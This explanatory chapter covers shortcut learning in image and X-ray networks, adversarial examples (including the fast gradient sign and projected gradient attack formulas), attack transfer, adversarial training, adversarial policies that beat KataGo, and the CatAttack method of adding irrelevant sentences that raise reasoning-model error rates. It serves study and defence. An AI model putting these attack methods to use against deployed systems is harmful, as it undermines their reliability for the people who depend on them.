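An experiment found that image-recognition networks of several designs favored texture over shape, while people favored shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. The other three networks also preferred texture, by margins from modest to wide.

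Relying on texture works because ImageNet requires little else. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses still included the correct label for 70% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the link between texture and category but mostly keeps the shape. The small-patch network, retrained on these pictures, reached only 10% accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%, and its share of shape choices on the conflicting pictures rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify mainly by texture or mainly by shape, depending on the training data.

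Texture is a real property of elephants, but relying on it counts as a shortcut if users expect the network to recognise silhouettes and line drawings, where the ImageNet networks did far worse than people. Relying on shape alone reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network trained only on repainted pictures got 60% of them right with its first guess, compared with 76% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture, with a final round on ordinary photographs, brought accuracy back to slightly above the standard network's level.

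### Chest X-rays at home and elsewhere

In 2020, many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this type and tested them at other hospitals. One of their training sets, built in the usual way, combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with about 112,000 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it.

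The researchers measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random X-ray from a COVID-19 patient a higher score than a random X-ray from someone without the disease. A perfect network gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The networks scored 0.992 to 0.995 on held-out images from the sources used for training, but 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Training on a second dataset, from hospitals in one region of Spain, gave much the same result even though its sources were more alike.

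DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when they counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease that a radiologist could see. They traced part of the problem to the left and right markers on the X-rays and to the position of the patient's shoulders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) later showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts.

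The X-ray networks shared a shortcut and were also somewhat underspecified. Every version did much worse on images from outside the training source, which points to a defect in the data. But scores also varied between repeated trainings, about ten times as much on outside images as on images from the training source. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that a published recipe can produce "a whole range of models" because of randomness in training. Janizek said that changing the network's design had little effect compared with the large effect of collecting better data.

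### Why training settles on shortcuts

The training loss does not penalise a shortcut that gives the right answers, so training can end at one. This happens often, partly because of which rules gradient descent finds first.

Consider a toy network that adds up two signals:

score = w₁ · shape + w₂ · background

In the training data, both signals always identify the animal correctly. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +10 or −10. Both weights start at zero. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the size of its signal, so every step changes the background weight w₂ ten times as much as the shape weight w₁. With ten times the weight and ten times the signal, the background contributes 100 times as much to the score. The model therefore classifies a cow on sand as a camel, even though shape alone would have been enough to classify every training picture.

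Early success also slows further learning. With the usual loss, the size of each correction is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer. The gap is 0.5 at the start. Once the background has raised the probability to 0.98, the gap is 0.02 and the corrections are 25 times smaller, so they do little to strengthen the shape signal. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks, where training with this loss tends to stop improving the network once it has found a simple predictor.

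Exceptions in the training data discourage a network from relying on a shortcut. A picture of a cow on sand has a high loss as long as the network relies on the background, so training keeps adjusting the weights towards using shape. The usual COVID-19 collections had no such exceptions, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the known techniques for reducing shortcuts do not work when the association is perfect.

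Networks tend to learn simple rules first, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Which rules are simple depends on the network as well as the task. The network that sorted stars from moons could easily learn to use location, but a convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it applies the same weights to every patch of a picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that it is usually hard to work out which rules a given design favours. Any network has to favour some rules over others, since a finite set of examples never singles out one rule. Favouring simple rules probably also helps networks to learn general patterns instead of memorising their examples.

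### Whether more data removes shortcuts

Most of the networks above were trained on fairly small or narrow collections. A collection of billions of pictures will include many cows on beaches, so training on larger collections might solve the problem of shortcuts.

If 2% of photographs are exceptions, they contribute the same share of the average loss whether the collection has a thousand photographs or a billion. More data could still help, because a network can memorise 20 exceptions but would have difficulty memorising 20 million, and may have to learn the shape instead. Teney and colleagues argue, however, that scaling up data and networks cannot by itself provide the missing knowledge about a task, although they accept that data from several distinct environments can provide some of it.

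*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 public models that match pictures with captions. The largest model had nearly 60 times as many weights as the smallest, and the training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. In one test, the models had to identify the hair colour of celebrities in a set of pictures where blond men are rare. In a harder one, they had to tell urban cars from country cars in artificial pictures where both the background and a nearby object could mislead. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst.

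The researchers ranked the models by size and by score and measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Model size correlated at 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with the hair test and only 0.05 with the car test. The amount of training data correlated at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41 with the same three scores. So more data seems to help, while a bigger model does little against two shortcuts at once. In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on the car test, though nearly half of them improved on it.

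The quality of the training data mattered too. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the car test, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages cover different sets of models, so filtering may not account for the whole gap. ImageNet accuracy was again a poor predictor of performance on the car test. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

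Chatbots that accept pictures have learned from even broader data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions in which some detail of a picture suggests a wrong answer, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. None of the 15 models they tested got more than 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although the models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. These scores are low partly because the researchers picked the questions from those that GPT-4o, one of the models tested, got wrong. Newly generated pictures with the same misleading details are a fairer test, especially for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that were not used to choose the questions. They scored 50% and 51% on these pictures, compared with 85% and 82% on ordinary questions. Stronger models have since replaced both.

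Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on generated pictures covering many different shortcuts, which raised its accuracy on shortcuts not covered in the fine-tuning from 35% to 78%. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that it had been relying on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.

Some recent medical networks still perform well on scans from outside sources. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies. On the same scale as the X-ray results, a network that tells COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs in CT scans scored 0.91 on scans from the same source as its training data and 0.90 on outside scans, and one that detects prostate cancer went from 0.95 to 0.91. A network that finds multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans scored 0.84 on outside scans, or 0.93 when its developers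 added artificial scans to the training data. Six studies are too few to show what is typical, but they show that a large loss is not inevitable.

A good result at a second hospital does not prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can tell a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that partly relies on sex will do better than guessing at both, and its score at the second will look like success.

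## What an adversarial example is and how one is made

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported two odd findings about image networks, one about the meaning of single neurons and the other about the effect of tiny changes to a picture.

Researchers had been interpreting a neuron by collecting the held-out pictures that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, the top pictures for one neuron all had a rounded lower stroke. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer, and found that the top pictures had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activity as a whole and not in its individual neurons. They judged the similarities by eye, so the evidence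 is weaker than a measurement. They also warned that the top pictures reveal little about how a network behaves on other inputs.

The researchers also found that every picture they tried, on every network they studied, had an almost identical version that the network got wrong. They changed randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network from 2012, labelled all of them "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

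### A definition with a budget

Let F(x) be the category to which a network gives the highest probability, and let y be the correct answer for the input x. A changed input x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- F(x + δ) ≠ y, so the network's answer is wrong
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the perturbation budget
- the correct answer for x + δ is still y

The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm). Some studies use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a big change to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour pictures in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03.

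Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong answer and searched for the smallest change that produced it, without fixing a maximum size in advance. If researchers do fix a maximum, they can define a network's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it gets right and that no allowed change can make it get wrong. They can't try every allowed change, so they run strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. One of the paper's networks, which had no special training to resist attacks, had an ordinary accuracy of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%.

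### Noise, distribution shift and shortcuts

Adversarial changes are much more damaging than random noise. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues cut a simple classifier's accuracy to 0% with crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half were still labeled correctly.

Distribution shift can happen without an attacker, as when Beery's network did worse at new camera-trap locations because places differ. An attacker instead chooses an input based on how the network, or one like it, responds.

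A shortcut is a rule that a network follows, while an adversarial example is an input, which can exploit a shortcut. Someone who knew that a network relied on grass and sand could fool it with a photograph of a cow on a beach. But that photograph would not be a small change to an existing one, so it would fall outside any normal perturbation budget.

### Four hard cases

A computer can check the conditions on the network's answer and the size of the change. People have to judge whether the correct answer has stayed the same, and most of the difficult cases depend on that judgment.

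By the definition above, an altered picture is not an adversarial example if the change alters the correct answer. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no longer shows anything. Smaller changes can also alter the correct answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, collected the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled their best network and had three team members and the language model GPT-4 label them. The labellers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Benchmarks count all 727 as failures of the network, although they are not adversarial examples.

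A network can also confidently label a meaningless image, but this image is not an adversarial example because it has no correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such images "rubbish class examples". They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit network. It gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98% of them, and its average confidence in these answers was 93%. They could train a network to reject plain noise, but noise altered by a single calculated step still fooled it.

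Visible marks on a road sign can be adversarial. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, and an older Tesla camera system misread the limit by 50 miles an hour. The tape changed some pixels completely, so it exceeded any small limit on the change per pixel, but it stayed within a limit on the altered area. Drivers would still read the sign correctly. If the tape had got there by accident, the same misreading would count as distribution shift.

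Text needs a different kind of budget because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't be changed by 0.03. Suppose an arithmetic problem says that Anna has five apples and buys three more, and someone inserts the sentence "Her brother is nine." The answer is still eight. If an attacker tried many such sentences until one made a language model answer 17, the altered problem is an adversarial example with a budget of one irrelevant sentence. It would be just an unusual test question if a teacher had written the sentence without any model in mind. This budget is harder to check than a pixel limit, because an added sentence can subtly change what a question means.

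### Following the gradient

Training keeps the inputs fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack can use the same calculus the other way round, keeping the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. Szegedy and colleagues did this with a slow search for the smallest successful change. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

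x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The gradient has one slope per pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 and slopes of 2, −0.1 and 0.4. With ε = 0.01, they become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.91. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, it would rise by 0.01 × (2 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.025, and no other change within the budget could raise it more.

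One such step with a budget of 0.25 made a digit network misclassify 89.4% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large ImageNet network's label for a photograph with a step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

The loss is not really straight, so the slopes change as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent takes this into account by repeating a smaller step:

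xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pulls any pixel that has moved too far from its original value back to the edge of the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues showed that taking more steps makes the attack stronger, using a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary pictures, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven smaller steps and 45.8% after twenty.

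To test whether a better search would find much more damaging changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The restarts ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that attacks relying on gradients alone will not find much worse changes. The experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

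### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are distributed among pictures like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so rare that they never turn up in a test, yet close to every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that many tiny changes to a picture add up to a large change in the network's output.

A linear classifier might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and add up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by 0.007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.05 × 0.007 = 0.00035 to the score, and together they add 3.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is only 0.00035 × √10,000 = 0.035. The aligned changes have 100 times the effect, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

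Whether 3.5 is a lot depends on the scale of the scores. If the classifier turns its score into a probability in the usual way, an answer with a probability of 95% has a score of about 2.9. Lowering the score by 3.5 reduces that probability to 36%, while a typical random change leaves it at about 95%.

In general, with n inputs and an average weight size of m, an aligned change moves the score by εmn. As n grows, the total effect rises even though ε, the limit on the change to each input, stays the same. This is the same bound that applied earlier to the linear model with a million coefficients, and an attacker can reach it by aligning the change with the weights. This also explains why random noise has little effect.

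A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong after the one-step attack with a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers choose nearly linear parts, such as ReLUs, which are easy to train. For contrast, they tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, its average confidence on ordinary digits was only 60.6%, and they note that such models do not generalise very well.

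"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested the idea that adversarial examples are scattered among ordinary inputs the way rational numbers are scattered among the reals. When a picture was moved steadily further in the attack direction, the wrong answers filled one long continuous stretch instead of appearing in isolated spots.

### Objections to the linear explanation

A picture's score, like the attack's effect on it, is the sum of 10,000 small contributions. If an ordinary picture with input values of around 0.5 lined up with the weights as closely as the attack does, its score would be about 250, and a change of 3.5 would hardly matter. The linear account therefore works only if ordinary scores are small compared with the number of inputs, and it does not explain why they are. Tanay and Griffin (2016) reject this account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon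 of Adversarial Examples* and propose instead that the boundary between two categories can be tilted and lie very close to the data.

There is also direct evidence from deep networks. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that switch on the same neurons, and researchers can count how many of these regions a straight line crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its one-step adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear in the direction where the explanation requires it to be linear.

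Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against the one-step attack, with a large limit on the size of the change, had no resistance to the attack that repeats the step. The loss was therefore not linear within that limit, since one step would otherwise have found the worst change. Some of the successful changes even pointed partly against the gradient at the original input. When the limit was small, they found that the loss was often linear enough for one step to find nearly the worst change.

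Goodfellow and colleagues therefore seem to be right that linearity is enough to make a model fragile when it has many inputs and its scores on ordinary inputs are modest. Linearity also explains why such a crude one-step attack works. It is much weaker as a complete account of why deep networks fail, and other researchers look for the cause in the geometry of the data or in the features that networks learn.

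### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half, then trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered the test images so that the first network misclassified every one.

| Changes to the test pictures | Errors, different layout, same half | Errors, same layout, other half |
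|---|---|---|
| Crafted for the first network, typical size about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool one network seldom fool another trained on different pictures, but somewhat larger changes in the same direction often do. So the direction's effect is not specific to one training run, or even to one set of training examples.

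On the linear view, networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave examples crafted for a deep network to a shallow linear classifier. When both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for a radial basis function network was 54.3%, which fits the idea that shared linear behaviour causes much, but not all, of this agreement.

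For the same reason, averaging many networks gives little protection. A combination of twelve networks trained to recognize digits misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool the whole group and 87.9% of those made to fool just one member.

Keeping a network's weights secret does not stop an attacker, who can train a substitute network and make adversarial examples that transfer from it to the original. Transfer works less well against networks trained to resist attack. A seven-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues left 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a copy without protective training. The last figure is almost the same as with no attack, so testing the network only that way would have made it seem nearly immune.

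### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss instead of the average ordinary loss. In each round, projected gradient descent searches for a damaging change to every picture in the batch, and then an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. The next round needs new attacks because the old ones were computed for the previous weights. If the worst-case loss for a picture became very small, no allowed change to it could fool the network. In practice the attack only approximates the worst change, so a low loss on the changed pictures does not rule out another allowed change that fools the network.

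Training on images with random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that digit-recognition networks trained this way still misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step adversarial examples, about as many as an unprotected network. Training on one-step adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits.

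Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on harder pictures. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the kind Mądry and colleagues used got 95.2% of the test pictures right, against 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the repeated attack, the networks gave every picture the same category, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because each training step includes a whole attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

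### How robust image networks are now

Many proposed defences have turned out to block only the attacks their designers tried. The fixed set of attacks used by RobustBench, known as AutoAttack, makes scores comparable, and the site's maintainers also invite attacks tailored to a particular defence. In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*, which lists these results:

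| Benchmark and budget per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary pictures | Best model without adversarial training, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three records come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took networks already trained adversarially and added an operation that suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. This weakens the attack more than it harms ordinary recognition, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.7% and the ImageNet record from 59.6%. Networks trained on web-scale collections of pictures have done better on ImageNet, but nearly all the leaderboard's models for that benchmark used no extra training data.

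The last column overstates how much ordinary accuracy a network loses when it is made robust, because it compares different kinds of network. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same layout and found that the robust models' ordinary accuracy was 4 to 14 points lower on average, depending on the benchmark and the budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who held the previous CIFAR-10 record, tried to work out how far bigger networks and more data could go. They fitted the results of many training runs to a formula:

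loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that they estimated, with adjustments for the quality of artificially generated pictures. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network had needed a little over 10²¹ operations. This is a projection for one method of training, and a better method could change it. Amini and colleagues added 1.6 points to the same record without training a larger network.

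People would score only about 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated 90.5% by assuming that people would correctly label every attacked picture the network got right, and adding the average score of three team members on the rest. Three people are a small sample, but the estimate agrees well with the predicted plateau. Removing the 727 pictures that no longer matched their labels raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the faulty pictures don't explain why the network does worse than people.

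## Adversarial failures in systems that outperform people

Image networks are more easily fooled than people by deliberately altered images, so their failures might only mean that they have not yet mastered the task. If so, a system that outperforms every human should have few such failures. The board game Go is a good test of this because its best programs are far stronger than professional players, and every game already involves an opponent trying to win.

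In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Self-play and the positions it leaves out

KataGo is a very strong Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, guided by both outputs. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

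The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays both sides of each game. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its win estimate towards the actual result. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Self-play trains the network only on positions that occur in its games, a tiny part of the roughly 10¹⁷² that are possible. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, the side that owns the group does not defend it, and the other side, which uses the same network, does not attack it. The games then provide no examples that would correct the mistake. If such groups are rare, misjudging them also adds very little to the average loss.

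In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A real training run, with a limited network and a limited number of games, may stop far short of that.

### An attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves, but it had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would almost never beat a strong player, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper search as it began to win.

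Their first adversary used a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, even without the block on passing, at every search depth they tried:

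| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, to ten million visits, lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. At that setting, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

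The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. So the weakness doesn't depend on one memorised sequence of moves. The same strategy beat Leela Zero, another strong program, and other players have since used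 it against several more. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a program called ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either.

### Why the ring goes unnoticed

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has proposed an explanation based on how the network counts liberties. The network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. It could count the liberties of a long line of stones by passing a running total along the line and adding each stone's liberties in turn. This method works for lines and branching shapes, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and the same liberties can be counted again, so a ring with four liberties might appear to have eight.

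Some evidence supports this. When Wu edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training would put little pressure on the network to replace a simple method that nearly always works. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that the misjudgement arises because the network is convolutional and saw too few examples of rings in training.

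Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places on the board. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results suggest where the error arises, but they don't show that those channels count liberties.

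Later work casts doubt on the convolutional part of the explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from distant parts of the board within one layer. They estimated that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

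They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, but it may not be the full explanation either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, they put the probability of a successful attack at 70% for a convolutional network and 24% for one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed design seems to help, though they did not train a new adversary against it. The 70% figure suggests that a network can also learn the weakness from human games, which would make sense if the main problem is that rings are rare.

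### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then tested it against new adversaries and tried two defences of their own.

One defense was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other defense was the vision transformer. The table shows how often each defended program lost to an adversary newly trained or adapted to beat it. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

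| Defended program | Losses to a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

These losses all involved rings, but Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that needed none. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo still plays at a superhuman level, but it was less effective against deeper search.

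Nine rounds of training against adversaries gave KataGo narrow protection. In each round it quickly learned to beat the current adversary more than 95% of the time. Yet a separately trained adversary, built with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits per move and 4% when it used 4,096. Human players would find the new rings similar to the old ones and no harder to handle.

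Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work, if someone finds a faster way to generate them.

The newest network they attacked is from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since then. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start in the deciding game, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won it by avoiding fights and securing territory, which is ordinary good play, so the match is little evidence of whether the weakness remains.

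### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Go programs only play Go, and a system with broader abilities might be harder to mislead. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, solve mathematics problems that most people cannot. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would make these models fail when added to a problem.

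Their method, CatAttack, searched for these sentences on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They took 1,618 problems that V3 had answered correctly and had another language model suggest additions, up to 20 times per problem, until V3 got the answer wrong. This worked for 574 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also seemed to fail on 114 of the altered problems. When people checked these 114, only about 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. So roughly half of the 114 were genuine adversarial examples.

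The researchers then picked three sentences that could be added to the end of any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The figures below show how many times more often each model made a mistake with an added sentence than without it.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
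| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |

In the headline result, the three sentences together tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. This probably overstates their effect, because the combined rate counts a problem as failed if R1 got any of its three versions wrong. Even if the added sentences did nothing, three independent attempts with a 1.5% chance of error would produce at least one mistake about 4.4% of the time. The error rates for each sentence separately are a better guide, though 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four mistakes. The sentence about cats had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's summary uses it as an example of a sentence that more than doubles the chance of a mistake.

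The question about 175 is also not really irrelevant, since it suggests an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61 without the question. With the question added, R1 wrote about seven times as much, ran into contradictions and settled on 175, reasoning that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175". The added sentences made other models write more too. About 26% of responses from OpenAI's o1 became more than 1.5 times as long, but the researchers did not report o1's error rate.

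*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026) provides stronger evidence from a larger test. It tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed. With the passage, average accuracy fell from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The worst affected lost 27 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models that cannot reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall but did not reduce the harm from the passage. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was included.

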